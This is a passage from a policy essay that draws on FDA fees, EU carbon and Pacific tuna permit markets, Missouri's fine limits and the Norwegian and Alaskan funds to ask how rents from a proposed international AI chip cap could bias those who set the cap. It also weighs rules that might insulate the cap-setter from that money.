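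In return for the money, the agency promised to decide most applications by fixed deadlines, and approval times roughly halved during the 1990s. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or given a serious new warning. The FDA disputed the data, and the researchers had to correct some of them. If the pattern is real, the deadlines attached to the fees did harm, even though the agency earned nothing extra by approving a drug.

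The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion the same year, estimating that faster access to new drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. So patients may have gained overall even if the deadlines led to some bad approvals.

Neither study compared drugs by how much they earned for the agency, as Frakes and Wasserman did with patents, so it is not certain that the FDA's fees cause less bias. The agency also depends on the industry because the law that allows the fees expires every five years, and the agency negotiates with drug companies over what it will promise in the next one.

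### Incentives for a chip agency

The Indiana study is the best evidence that money influences decisions most when the people who decide, or their employer, keep it. An agency that both set the compute cap and depended on a fee per chip would be in the same position as an Indiana city with its own court. Funding the agency through dues, as MIRI's draft agreement does, would avoid this.

Member states could also take over the agency's financial interest in fees, as American counties did with seized property. If a looser cap brings the agency another $100 million in fees and the member states cut their dues by the same amount, the agency's staff gain nothing and have little reason to favor the looser cap. The states, which vote on the cap, are $100 million better off.

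An agency's income is easier to separate from its decisions about individual projects than from the cap. An agency that reviewed large training runs could charge the same fee whether or not it approved them, as the FDA does with drug applications. But revenue from almost any charge on chips changes with the number of chips. The members could keep the agency's income the same by raising the fee whenever they tightened the cap, as in the earlier example of a $100 fee. That income could easily pay for inspectors, but the members could not guarantee a large dividend this way, because no fee can raise more than buyers are willing to pay.

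None of these studies directly tested whether bias is weaker when outsiders can check a decision, but speeding fines in Massachusetts are weak evidence that it is. State law set the fine at $50 plus $10 for each mile per hour beyond the first 10 over the limit, so a driver going 15 over should have paid $100. Officers charged about $108 on average. The form they filled in did not show the formula, and most drivers probably did not know it. By contrast, a competitor can challenge a bad patent in court, and doctors may eventually notice that a drug is harming patients.

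A compute cap would be harder to check than any of these decisions, because nobody can measure the safe level. But it would get more attention than a speeding ticket, because governments, companies and researchers around the world would argue over a single figure.

Letting inspectors keep the fines they imposed would give them a reason to look for violations, which might make the cap more effective. But the behavior of police in New York and Indiana suggests that inspectors would focus on the violations most likely to bring in money. They might pursue a large American company that filed its paperwork late, because it would probably pay, and neglect a government hiding a cluster of chips in a military base, which would be much more dangerous but probably would not pay. Under MIRI's draft agreement, even a university with 20 undeclared H100s would be breaking the rules, so an agency that needed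 money would have plenty of easy targets.

Officials in Massachusetts, Indiana and the patent office responded most to money when they were short of it. A chip agency funded by a fixed fee on new chips would be short of money whenever the cap was tightened, and most of all during a halt in production, when its inspectors would have to confirm that every factory had closed.

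## Governments that sell limited permits: carbon allowances and tuna fishing days

Unlike police officers and patent examiners, who decide one case at a time, the European Union and a group of Pacific island states limit a total quantity, sell rights within the limit and keep the money. This makes them a closer comparison for a chip fund.

### How the EU's carbon market works

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, covers power plants, factories, ships and some flights. A company must hand over one allowance for each tonne of greenhouse gas it emits. Governments auction many of the allowances and give others to industry for free. Companies can trade allowances or save them for later.

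The cap is the number of new allowances issued each year. According to the European Commission's *On the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025), the cap falls from 1.41 billion in 2024 to 1.21 billion in 2026. On the current schedule, it reaches zero around 2039.

The EU's carbon allowance auctions raised €43.2 billion in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026). Nguyen and Moscovici calculate in *Conditionalities, Earmarking, Frontloading* (2026) that about three quarters of the revenue from 2021 to 2024 went directly to national budgets. The governments that receive this money also vote on the cap, together with the European Parliament, after the Commission proposes it. But auction revenue is only about half a percent of what EU governments collect in total, so they depend on it little more than American states depend on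 tobacco settlements.

The EU also runs a reserve, because companies had accumulated far more allowances than they needed. If the surplus in circulation exceeds 833 million allowances, the EU moves some of the next year's auction supply into the reserve. If the surplus falls below 400 million, the EU releases some from the reserve. It cancels any allowances in the reserve above 400 million, and had cancelled 3.2 billion by the end of 2024.

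### A plan to sell the reserve

In May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Commission proposed REPowerEU, a plan to end the EU's reliance on Russian fossil fuels. The Commission wanted to cover €20 billion of the cost by selling an estimated 250 million allowances from the reserve, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament negotiators reach agreement on financing 'REPowerEU' through ETS revenues*.

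Frans Timmermans, the EU's climate chief, argued that the number of allowances on the market in 2030 would still be consistent with the EU's emissions target, because extra sales would enlarge the surplus and the EU would then hold back more allowances in later years. The environmental think tank Sandbag tested this with a model of the market. In one scenario in its *RePowerEU* (2022), at a price of €80, the EU sells 250 million allowances from the reserve and later takes back only 105 million more than it otherwise would. Companies could use the other 145 million to emit more.

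Sandbag also pointed out that if Timmermans was right, the sale would raise no extra money in the long run, since later auctions would shrink by the same amount. It might even lose money, because the €20 billion was about 2 percent of the value of all the decade's allowances, and a lasting 2 percent fall in the price would destroy as much value as the sale raised. The price had recently been around €100 and dropped to €79 after the announcement, though Sandbag thought other temporary influences had been holding it up. REPowerEU would have received its €20 billion anyway, while national treasuries and companies that owned allowances bore the loss. A single program can therefore gain from a looser cap even when governments as a whole do not.

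A government that needs to raise a fixed sum from permits must sell more of them when the price falls. Raising €20 billion takes 200 million allowances at €100 each, but 333 million at €60. Markus Krebber, who runs the German power company RWE, and Felix Matthes, a climate economist at the Öko-Institut, warned of a "vicious circle" in which extra sales lowered the price and forced the EU to sell still more (summarized in Amelang 2022, *EU plans to sell more permits could "destroy" vital CO2 trade*).

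Other critics worried about the precedent. Carbon Market Watch's *Pillaging the EU's carbon market to fight the energy crunch is self-defeating* (2022) warned that the reserve would become a "piggy bank to be smashed open at whim." *Financing REPowerEU*, a paper in the Dutch government's official publications, suggested instead selling allowances planned for 2027 to 2030 a few years early, which would raise money quickly without adding to the total.

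### What the EU actually sold

Parliament and the national governments rejected the reserve sale and agreed on a different plan in December 2022 (Young, 2022, *RepowerEU financing agreed*). The plan became law as *Regulation (EU) 2023/435* (European Parliament and Council, 2023). The EU would raise €8 billion by bringing forward national auctions from 2027–2030. The other €12 billion would come from allowances meant for the Innovation Fund, which supports new clean technology. In compensation, the fund would receive 27 million reserve allowances that the EU would otherwise have cancelled.

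| Source of allowances | Effect on timing | Direct effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| National auctions planned for 2027–2030 (€8 billion) | Sold earlier | None |
| Innovation Fund (€12 billion) | Sold earlier | None |
| Reserve, to refill the Innovation Fund | Available by 2030 | 27 million more |

The final plan therefore mostly changed when the EU sold allowances and who received the money. The 27 million additional allowances, about 2 percent of the 2026 cap, are far fewer than the 145 million in Sandbag's scenario. They still increase permitted emissions, which the EU accepted to help pay for something else.

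Selling allowances early can also change the total indirectly. The surplus at the end of 2025 was 1,023 million, and the reserve's rules required the EU to withhold everything above 833 million, or 190 million allowances, from auctions over the following year. If early sales had added another 10 million to the surplus, the EU would have withheld another 10 million, and cancelling those would have reduced total emissions. But smaller auctions from 2027 to 2030 should shrink the surplus, so the EU would withhold fewer allowances later. The Commission also proposed in April 2026 to stop cancelling allowances in the reserve. The plan's final effect on the total could therefore be somewhat more or less than 27 million.

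The sales began in July 2023 and probably lowered the price for a while, since they increased supply when companies already had plenty of allowances. FXStreet's *EU carbon surplus rises 3% on RePowerEU supply* (2025) quotes a Commerzbank analyst who attributed most of the rise in the surplus during 2024 to REPowerEU. It is hard to tell how much the sales lowered the price, because emissions had also fallen sharply in 2023 as renewable power expanded.

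A mild version of the vicious circle occurred. When negotiators reached their deal, an allowance cost €88.64, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU agrees to tap carbon market for 20 billion in energy pivot*. At that price, 90 million allowances would have raised the €8 billion due from national auctions. The EU sold 111 million, at an average of about €72. In July 2025 it had to bring forward another 14 million, according to the European Commission's *Revised 2025 and 2026 EU ETS auction calendars published* (2025). These came from later national auctions, so the lower price left governments with fewer allowances to sell after 2026 but did not raise the total number of allowances.

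Prices then recovered, and the sales ended early. The law required the EU to stop once it had raised the money, and by August 31, 2026 at the latest. It reached the €8 billion target on June 22, according to the European Commission's *Suspension of auctioning of Member States Recovery and Resilience Facility allowances* (2026), which expected the €12 billion part to finish in mid-July. Carbon Pulse's *EEX will stop REPowerEU carbon auctions once €20 bln target is hit* (2026) estimated that stopping early could reduce that year's planned sales by about 20 million allowances. The extra sales were over by August, and RiEnergia (2026) lists the smaller auctions among the reasons the price held up that month.

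### Industry's influence on the carbon cap

The EU's latest reform suggests that governments care more about industry's costs than about auction revenue. In March 2026, ten governments, including Italy and Poland, asked to keep giving industry free allowances after 2034, even though they would lose the revenue from auctioning them. Nguyen and Moscovici cite an estimate that ending free allowances two years late would reduce auction revenue by €30 billion between 2026 and 2040, and a six-year delay would reduce it by €90 billion.

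Poland also wants the cap to fall by 2.4 percent a year instead of 4.3 percent. A slower decline might raise or lower revenue, depending on how much the allowance price fell, but governments defend it mainly as relief for factories. In July, the Commission proposed letting companies keep free allowances for longer. CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) attributes the reform to industry pressure, which fits Stigler's account of regulation better than a theory based on government revenue.

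The July proposal also supports the warning about a precedent. Its Investment Booster would use 400 million allowances, worth about €30 billion, from existing reserves to support clean investment in industry. That is almost fifteen times as many as the 27 million in the REPowerEU deal. RiEnergia reports that traders were relieved that the allowances were not new and would reach companies gradually over ten years, as their projects cut emissions. But if the EU would otherwise have cancelled them, using them still raises the total that companies can emit. Parliament and the national governments have yet to approve the plan.

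### Fishing days in the Pacific

Fishing fees make up a far larger share of some Pacific governments' budgets. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement are the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. Their waters supply much of the world's skipjack, the tuna in most cans. Foreign companies catch a large part of it with purse seiners, ships that surround schools of fish with a net.

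The countries used to limit the number of ships, and each negotiated its own fees, so fleets could play them off against one another and typically paid only a few percent of the value of their catch. In December 2007, the countries introduced the Vessel Day Scheme, which limits fishing time instead. The participants, which also include Tokelau, a territory of New Zealand, agree on a total number of days for the year, recently about 45,000. They divide it according to past fishing in each participant's waters and estimates of how much tuna lives there. Each government sells its days to fishing companies and can trade days with the other governments. A day at sea counts as half a day for a ship shorter than 50 meters and as a day and a half for one longer than 80 meters.

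The governments also agreed on a minimum price, which rose from $5,000 a day in 2012 to $8,000 in 2015, and many days sold for more. Their combined income grew from about $60 million in 2010 to roughly $500 million a year by the late 2010s. Averaged over 45,000 days, their income rose from about $1,300 to $11,000 a day.

The fisheries scientist Johann Bell and colleagues reported in 2021 that tuna fees had recently supplied about 70 percent of government revenue in Kiribati, more than 80 percent in Tokelau and over half in Tuvalu. In Papua New Guinea, which has mines, gas and a much larger population, the share was only 1 or 2 percent. Kiribati and Tuvalu have few other exports and could hardly replace the money by taxing their small populations. Of the real cases considered here, this one shows the strongest fiscal dependence, and the governments that receive the fees also set the limit.

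Selling permits can also make a government vulnerable to its customers. In early 2016, American fishing companies missed a payment of about $17 million for fishing days they had agreed to buy, complaining that the price was too high after tuna prices had fallen. The US government gave notice that it would leave the treaty that gave its ships access, and island governments that had budgeted for the money had to find new buyers. The two sides later agreed on more flexible terms, and the United States stayed in the treaty.

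### Has the limit on fishing held?

The countries have kept a limit, but they loosened it early on. The international commission that manages tuna in the region first told them to hold fishing at its 2004 level. From 2013, it let them use the higher 2010 level instead, accepting the growth in fishing that the earlier limit should have prevented. In recent years, official counts of fishing days have stayed close to the agreed number.

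Those counts leave out some fishing. The scheme does not apply to the archipelagic waters of Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands, the seas enclosed by their islands. American ships also fished for years under their own treaty, outside the scheme's limits. There was also a dispute over what counts as a fishing day. Companies could get back days their ships spent traveling or sheltering from storms, and some claimed days when the crew had been searching for fish. Each exception may be reasonable, but together they allow more fishing than the official number of days.

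A fishing day also allows a larger catch than it used to. Crews attract tuna with floating rafts that carry satellite trackers and sonar, so they can tell remotely which raft has the most fish beneath it. A fixed number of days therefore becomes a weaker limit over time, as a fixed number of chips does when algorithms improve. Better equipment also makes each day more valuable to fishing companies, so governments can charge more for the same number of days even as the risk to the tuna grows.

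The tuna stocks are nevertheless in good condition. Scientists at the Pacific Community, a regional organization, estimated in 2022 that the spawning stock of skipjack was about half of what it would be without fishing. In 2023 they put yellowfin at just under half and bigeye at about a third. All three are above the 20 percent level below which the international commission considers a stock to be in danger.

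### Did scarcity serve conservation?

Supporters of the scheme argue that it gave governments a financial reason to conserve fish, because fishing companies pay high prices only if days are scarce. This is partly right. The price would collapse if the governments sold unlimited days, so they have a strong reason to keep some limit and to stop ships from fishing without paying. In 2010 they also began refusing licenses to ships that fished in certain areas of the high seas between their waters, which protected fish there and made the days they sold more valuable.

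The governments' income grew more than eightfold while the number of fishing days hardly changed. It grew mainly because they negotiated together and took a larger share of the profit, though high tuna prices also helped. Their experience shows that governments can make a great deal of money from a limit near the existing level of fishing, but not that they would tighten the limit if that were needed to protect the fish.

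A single government can also gain by selling too many days. Suppose Kiribati sells 10,000 of the 45,000 days at $11,000 each and then adds another 1,000. The total rises by 2.2 percent and, with a price elasticity of 1, the price falls by about $240 a day. Kiribati gains about $8 million, and the other governments together lose the same amount. Each member can therefore profit from overselling even when the group cannot, so the shared limit needs enforcement. Under the tobacco settlement, by contrast, sharing the money made it cheaper for a single state to reduce smoking.

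Bigeye tuna came closest to a real test. In 2014, scientists estimated that its spawning stock had fallen to 16 percent of the unfished level, below the danger line. Purse seiners catch young bigeye by accident around floating rafts. The region's governments relied mainly on banning fishing around rafts for a few months each year, and the island states did not sharply cut the number of fishing days they sold. The ban was sensible because it targeted the fishing that harmed bigeye most, but it also let the governments keep most of their income.

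In 2017, new measurements showed that scientists had misjudged how bigeye grow. Their estimate of the stock rose to about a third of the unfished level, which meant that most of the apparent crisis had been an error. If the governments had cut fishing days drastically in 2014, they would have lost a lot of money for little benefit. But they couldn't have known that, and the scientists might instead have overestimated the stock.

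Kiribati put revenue ahead of a conservation measure in another case. In 2015 it closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a reserve about the size of California, to commercial fishing. In 2021 it announced that it would reopen the area, citing lost income. The decision did not raise the total number of fishing days, and closing one area may do little to protect tuna, because they swim long distances and ships can catch them elsewhere. Still, the reversal suggests that a government that depends on fishing fees will find it hard to keep valuable waters closed.

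### Carbon and tuna compared

The need for revenue affected the two limits differently. The EU needed a fixed sum by a fixed date, so it sold allowances sooner and let companies emit slightly more in total. The Pacific governments needed a steady income, so they kept fishing days scarce enough to sell at a high price but had little reason to cut them much further.

The more dependent governments did not clearly behave worse. Auction revenue is a tiny part of European budgets, yet the Commission's first idea in an emergency was to sell allowances that were due for cancellation. Tuvalu and Kiribati depend largely on fishing fees, and their tuna stocks are healthy. This may be partly because overfishing would eventually reduce what companies pay them. The EU's allowances, by contrast, get no value from a natural resource. A chip fund would be more like the EU in this respect, because allowing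 too many chips would not reduce its income until a disaster happened.

Outsiders could also check the limits. European companies report their emissions every year and independent auditors verify them, so Sandbag could work out within days roughly how many extra tonnes the reserve sale would allow. The safe level of emissions is harder to determine, because scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes, but the EU's fair share of the world's remaining emissions is a political question.

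Tuna scientists estimate the safe level more directly. Every few years, they compare the stock with what it would be without fishing. Even so, their estimate of how many bigeye were left doubled when they got better data on the species. Research on AI risk has no equivalent of these assessments.

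## Rules that could keep the money from moving the cap

In the original invented market, raising the cap from 4 million chips to 8 million brings in another $80 billion a year. An insulating rule can only send that money to different people or make it harder for those who receive it to move the cap.

### Sending the money elsewhere

The most obvious rule is to give the rent to a body with no say over the cap, so that the states voting on the cap gain nothing directly from raising it. Norway tried this with liquor profits under the Bergen system, and North Carolina does it with fines. North Carolina's constitution reserves the "clear proceeds" of fines for the public schools (Denning, *Greenville's Red Light Camera Program Ruled Unconstitutional*). The legislature and the courts have taken this to mean at least 90 percent of the money (WUNC, 2024).

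The rule makes some enforcement hard to pay for. The city of Greenville wanted cameras to catch drivers who ran red lights, but 10 percent of the fines would not have covered the cost, so it sent all the fines to the Pitt County school board and billed the board for its expenses. According to *Fearrington v. City of Greenville* (North Carolina Court of Appeals, 2022), the board paid back about $707,000 and kept about $1.79 million, or 72 percent of the total. The court ruled that this was too little, and Greenville shut the program down eight months later. In May 2024 the state's Supreme Court reversed the ruling and allowed the arrangement.

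A chip agreement would face the same choice. The inspectors would need another source of money if all the rent went elsewhere, but letting them bill the recipient for their costs would give them little reason to keep those costs low. In Greenville, about $582,000 of what the board paid back covered the camera company's fees, so the company had an interest in keeping the program going even if the city made no profit.

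The recipient may also start to defend the source of its money. Carolina Journal reports that the school board joined the city in asking the Supreme Court to uphold the funding arrangement. A health charity that depended on chip rents would have no vote on the cap, but it could lobby the people who did, and it would attract more sympathy than a treasury would.

Governments can also benefit from rent sent elsewhere by cutting their own contributions to the recipient. Suppose the rent goes to a world health fund to which governments already give $50 billion a year. When a looser cap brings the fund another $80 billion, the governments can withdraw their $50 billion and spend it on something else. The fund is still $30 billion better off, and the governments have gained $50 billion from the looser cap without receiving any chip money, much as American counties gained from police seizures.

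The agreement could require governments to maintain their contributions, but nobody can observe what they would have given otherwise. A government that had planned to raise its contribution by 5 percent could leave it unchanged and claim to have kept its promise. It would be safer to choose a recipient that governments hardly fund, because they can recover only what they already give. If they had been giving the health fund $2 billion a year, they could recover at most $2 billion a year by cutting their contributions.

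### Missouri's limits on fine revenue

A milder rule would let governments keep some of the rent but limit its share of their budgets, so that none came to rely on it. Missouri has limited its towns' income from traffic fines this way since 1995. The first law, aimed at the notorious speed trap in Macks Creek, limited fines to 45 percent of a town's revenue and sent any excess to the county's schools. The legislature lowered the limit to 35 percent in 2009 and 30 percent in 2013, according to the Supreme Court of Missouri's decision in *City of Normandy v. Greitens*. In 2015, after the unrest in Ferguson, it lowered the limit to 20 percent for most of the state and 12.5 percent for St. Louis County, where Ferguson is.

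The towns' income from fines then fell steeply. *Dismantling Policing for Profit*, a law journal article, reports that Missouri's municipal courts collected $109.7 million in fines in 2014, $60.5 million in 2018 and $48.4 million in 2020. The pandemic probably explains part of the drop after 2018. The new limit may not explain all of the earlier drop, because lawsuits, new court rules and national attention were also pushing towns to fine people less.

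Compliance was uneven. Six towns were still above 20 percent in 2018, and two of them were above 30 percent. The Missouri State Auditor (2017) complained of "blatant disregard for financial reporting requirements." The 2015 limit also covered only traffic fines, so towns could still freely fine people for things like uncut grass. A second law in 2016 extended the limit to those fines, according to the Show-Me Institute, a Missouri think tank.

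*Fines and Fees in Flux* (2024), a study of sentencing in St. Louis, found that average fines for white defendants rose after the reform. Fees for Black defendants fell, but racial gaps in the total amounts remained.

The towns that depended most on fines fought the law. Normandy and 11 other municipalities in St. Louis County sued, along with two taxpayers, and a judge blocked the 12.5 percent limit in 2016 because the state constitution restricts laws that single out particular places. The Supreme Court of Missouri agreed in 2017. It later adopted a more lenient test for such laws, and the state asked the courts to lift the injunction. In *City of Normandy v. Kehoe* (2025), the Supreme Court refused, partly because it thought that old judgments should stay final. The county's towns therefore have the same 20 percent limit as the rest of the state. The states most dependent on chip money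 would probably also resist a treaty rule that applied only to them.

Even a well-enforced limit does nothing until a town reaches it. A town that gets 5 percent of its revenue from fines could quadruple them and keep every dollar. *Dismantling Policing for Profit* therefore recommends sending all fines to a state education fund, as a working group set up by Missouri's Supreme Court had also recommended. Under a statewide fund, a town's schools would receive only a small share of what its police collected.

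A limit might work better for chips, because the rent could be far larger than the amount a government may keep. If the US government received the whole rent in the original market but could keep only an amount equal to 1 percent of its revenue, about $50 billion, it would reach the limit at any cap a safety office was likely to consider, so it would gain nothing by raising the cap from 4 million to 8 million. With a 5 percent limit, it could keep $250 billion and would gain $10 billion from the same change. The limit therefore has to be well below the rent that the safe cap would produce.

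A strict limit is hardest on governments with few other sources of income. Macks Creek went bankrupt three years after the first law. The Associated Press (2015) reported that Northwoods, which got about 26 percent of its general revenue from its court, expected to lose $400,000 under the proposed 12.5 percent limit. Charging residents for trash collection would have replaced only $140,000 of that.

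### A fixed budget for the agency

The agency that inspects chips needs far less money than the rent would bring in, so its income is easy to separate from the cap. Member states could pay it fixed dues, as in MIRI's draft agreement, or give it an endowment. If the agency costs $1 billion a year and can spend 3 percent of its endowment annually, the endowment must be about $33 billion. In the original market, a cap of 4 million chips brings in that much rent in seven weeks.

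An agency funded by an endowment would not lose money when the cap fell, so its staff could recommend a halt to production without risking their salaries. Member states would also find it harder to punish the agency for an unwelcome report than if they funded it through dues. But they would also find it harder to discipline the agency if it did its job badly, and the endowment might be too small if the number of sites to inspect kept growing. The endowment should not include chipmakers' shares, because their price would vary with the cap.

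Neither arrangement changes what the member states gain. Even if its inspectors count chips honestly, a cap-setter that answers to ten treasuries still has to consider the $80 billion a year at stake.

### Saving the rents, as Norway does with oil

Norway saves its oil and gas income in a sovereign wealth fund and aims to spend only the fund's expected return. The government first estimated that return at 4 percent a year above inflation and has used 3 percent since its 2018 budget, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. The IMF reports that the fund was worth about 4.9 times the country's non-oil economy in 2024.

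The rule insulates the budget from sudden changes in oil income. In May 2026 the government raised its forecast of the year's oil and gas revenue from $60.7 billion to $78.7 billion because the Iran war had pushed up energy prices. It said the windfall should go into the fund, according to *Norway O&G Revenue Forecast Jumps 30% for '26* (2026). At 3 percent, saving another $18 billion allows only about $540 million of extra spending a year.

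The same rule would leave politicians who want money before the next election with little to gain from loosening a compute cap. If the cap rose from 4 million to 8 million for a year and a chip fund saved the extra $80 billion, the fund could spend only another $2.4 billion a year.

But the $2.4 billion would arrive every year forever, and at an interest rate of 3 percent, that income is worth $80 billion today. The rule therefore delays the reward without reducing it, and would not restrain a finance ministry that planned decades ahead. Ten years at the looser cap would add $800 billion to the fund and $24 billion to annual spending.

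Saving is most useful if chip production has to stop. Suppose a fund saves the whole rent for ten years at a cap of 4 million. It then has at least $2.4 trillion and can spend $72 billion a year even if nobody makes another chip. Its recipients would have much less reason to oppose a halt than people who lived on permit sales.

Norway shows that a government can follow a spending rule for a long time. Its experience is not evidence on whether saving would keep a cap strict, because the rule was never meant to limit how much oil the country pumps. The Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) puts planned spending this year at 2.7 percent of the fund, a little below the guideline, but the fund has grown so large that this still equals 12.6 percent of the non-oil economy. The IMF (2025) thinks the rule has served Norway well but worries about rising spending, which also tends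 to grow most when the economy needs it least. Norway now depends heavily on financial markets, though much less on each year's oil revenue.

A new chip fund would also have little to spend at first. After a year at a cap of 4 million, it could pay out $7.2 billion instead of $240 billion, and the workers and companies that the cap hurt might not be willing to wait.

### Alaska's equal dividend

Alaska's Permanent Fund also saves part of the state's oil income, but it pays a yearly dividend to nearly every resident. An equal dividend keeps money away from officials and spreads it so thinly that no recipient has much reason to lobby. In October 2026, almost 600,000 Alaskans were due to receive $1,000 each, plus $200 to help with energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

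Alaskans have voted to defend the dividend. In 1999 the state asked them whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and they rejected the idea by about five to one. The Alaska Division of Elections' *Official Election Pamphlet* (1999) shows that even supporters campaigned on protecting the check, with the slogan "Vote YES and guarantee your dividend."

*Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters* (Harstad, 2017) reports a poll of 1,004 voters conducted for a group that campaigns for cash payments. Respondents preferred paying a state sales or income tax to letting the government use part of the fund for services, by 58 percent to 27 percent. About 79 percent called the checks an important source of income for people in their community, up from 48 percent in 1984. The sponsor had an interest in these results, but they are consistent with the 1999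 vote.

The payments also raise voter turnout. The check arrives about a month before election day, and its size varies from year to year. James, Rivera and Smith (2022), in *Cash Transfers and Voter Turnout*, estimate that increasing the dividend by 10 percent, or about $180, raises turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points. The effect is concentrated among young people, poor people and racial minorities. Candidates know that voters care about the dividend. Persily (2026), in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer*, complains that politicians promise bigger dividends every election year.

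Yet the dividend has not been safe. State law has a formula for it, but in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of that year's payment. *Politicized?*, from the conservative news site Must Read Alaska, reports that legislators have negotiated the amount ever since and have tended to set it higher in election years. In one recent year they approved $1,000, when the formula would have given about $3,900. According to Stone (2026), in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*, Walker ran for governor again in 2026 and proposed ending the program with a final payment of $10,000.

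Olson's argument that large groups organize poorly did not hold in Alaska, where a popular dividend check turned a scattered public into a constituency that politicians compete for. Residents still lost much of their dividend when the state ran short of money.

Alaskans have been defending savings, however, not higher oil production. Their dividend comes from the fund's investments, so pumping more oil this year hardly changes next year's check. A chip dividend paid straight from permit sales would change with the cap. If 350 million people shared the rent, raising the cap from 4 million to 8 million chips would give each another $229 a year. If the fund saved the money first and paid out 3 percent annually, each year at the higher cap would add about $7 to every later check. A dividend from savings would therefore give voters much less reason to demand more chips, at least for the first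 few years.

### Borrowing and the levy base

A ban on borrowing against future rents would keep investors from acquiring a claim that a stricter cap might make worthless. The tobacco bonds are the main evidence for such a ban. A government could get around it through ordinary borrowing that it expects to repay with chip money, or by promising pensions that it could not otherwise afford. The ban would therefore have to cover long-term spending promises too, but it is hard to write a law that stops a government from relying on optimistic revenue forecasts.

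Setting the levy to raise a fixed total, as the FDA does with its fees, could remove the collector's interest in the cap. A chip fund that needed $100 billion a year would raise it by charging $25,000 per chip under a cap of 4 million, or $12,500 under a cap of 8 million. In the original market this works for any cap between about 1.4 million and 14.6 million chips. Outside that range the whole rent is less than $100 billion.

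A major advantage of charging a fixed total is that no one needs to know how buyers respond to prices. The collector has no financial reason to prefer one cap over another unless the rent falls too low to cover the charge.

But chipmakers would keep the rest of the rent, which would be $140 billion under a cap of 4 million and $220 billion under a cap of 8 million. The $80 billion gain from the higher cap would then go to an industry that already lobbies well instead of to the public. To prevent that, an auction would have to collect the whole rent, and someone would have to receive whatever exceeded the fixed total.

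### Britain's Climate Change Committee

Other rules change how the cap-setter decides without changing what happens to the money. One would have a technical office with its own budget work out the safe level. Britain does this for greenhouse gases through the Climate Change Committee, an independent body created by a 2008 law to advise on how much the country should emit. The government pays for it out of general funds, so it earns nothing when the Treasury sells more carbon allowances. Ministers may reject its advice on the national limits, called carbon budgets, but they have to publish their reasons.

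The committee's advice influences government policy. In a statement printed in Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, on June 2, 2026, the government accepted the committee's recommended limit for 2038 to 2042. The limit is 535 million tonnes of emissions over the five years, about 87 percent below the 1990 level. Parliament passed it into law on June 24, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026). The committee also reports to Parliament on the government's progress, so ministers who accept a target and then neglect it can expect public criticism.

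A strict limit for 2038 is easier to accept than one that companies have to pay for now. Britain also has a carbon market, which it set up after leaving the EU's. The British, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments decide its cap together. The National Audit Office's *UK Emissions Trading Scheme* (2025) reports that auctions had raised £17.8 billion for the Treasury since 2021. In 2023 the governments cut the cap for 2021 to 2030 by almost a third, from 1,366 million tonnes to 936 million, to match the national goal of net zero emissions by 2050.

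That was a large cut, but ministers chose the highest cap in the defensible range. The Climate Change Committee (2025) told them that the new cap was 49 million tonnes above the central path in the previous government's climate strategy and was too loose. It advised them not to raise the cap when shipping joined the market, since the excess could easily cover the 13 million tonnes that ships were expected to emit by 2030. The committee later gave similar advice about international voyages, according to Argus Media.

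Money for the Treasury probably does not explain this choice, although the choice resembles the earlier example of a cap-setter who believes that every cap in a range is safe and picks the one that raises the most money. The governments also released 53.5 million extra allowances between 2024 and 2027, according to DAERA, Northern Ireland's environment department, and this may have reduced their revenue. In 2024 they sold 69 million allowances at an average of about £37. If a quarter of the extra allowances were auctioned that year, the governments would have sold about 56 million without them, and would have raised more money at any average price above £46. A price that high is plausible, because the National Audit Office attributes part of the fall in the price to the announcement of the extra allowances.

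The Welsh Government said it chose the top of the range for a different reason, to give the companies in the market a smooth transition. As in the EU, concern for industry seems to have mattered more than revenue. An adviser with no stake in the revenue does nothing to stop pressure to protect industry.

Still, the committee quantified the gap, and advocates of a stricter cap could then quote the figure. It could do so because the government had published a path to compare the cap with. Reviewers of a compute cap would need a similar benchmark, such as an estimate of the safe number of chips, which the cap-setter would have to publish before it knew what the permits would sell for.

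A technical office could also set the cap itself, the way independent central banks set interest rates. Governments would then have to overrule it openly to get more money. But they would still appoint its leaders, and the great powers may be unwilling to let officials they do not control decide how many chips they can have.

### Formulas, votes and forecasts

A published formula would leave less room for a biased choice. Suppose the members agree on the total amount of AI work that the world's new chips may do, and the technical office measures how much work one chip can do as algorithms improve. The cap is then

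cap = permitted AI work / work per chip

If the permitted work equals what 12 million chips can do today, and algorithms become three times as efficient, the cap falls to 4 million chips without a vote. States could then no longer keep the money by delaying a decision.

Someone would still have to measure the work per chip. If it had tripled but the office reported that it had doubled, the cap would be 6 million instead of 4 million. In the original market that error would be worth $60 billion a year, and even an honest measurement could easily be that far off. Two or three teams could make separate estimates, and the formula could use the highest. Politicians could still stop following the formula, as they did with Alaska's dividend.

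Voting rules could make a cap easier to tighten than to loosen. Suppose again that six of ten states depend heavily on chip money. If loosening the cap took eight votes and tightening it took four, the six could not loosen it alone, and the other four could tighten it when new evidence of danger appeared. States might be afraid to join an agreement that let a minority tighten the cap permanently, so a tightening passed with only four votes could expire after a year unless a majority renewed it.

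This rule protects against only one of the two biases. If 12 million chips would be safe but 8 million would be better for the fund, the rule makes it easier to withhold the other 4 million and harder to restore them. That may be acceptable if too many chips could cause a catastrophe and too few would only slow the economy, but people who expect AI to cure diseases would consider the loss from too few chips more serious.

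The members could also forbid treasury officials to send revenue forecasts to the office that sets the cap. Such a rule would have barred Ferguson's finance director from asking the police chief for more tickets. But the office could soon estimate the revenue itself by multiplying a chip's price by the number of chips. The rule might be most useful in court, where a leaked email about revenue could be grounds for overturning a decision. The office would still need to know what people lose when they have fewer chips, because that loss is a legitimate reason to prefer a higher cap.

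### A combined design

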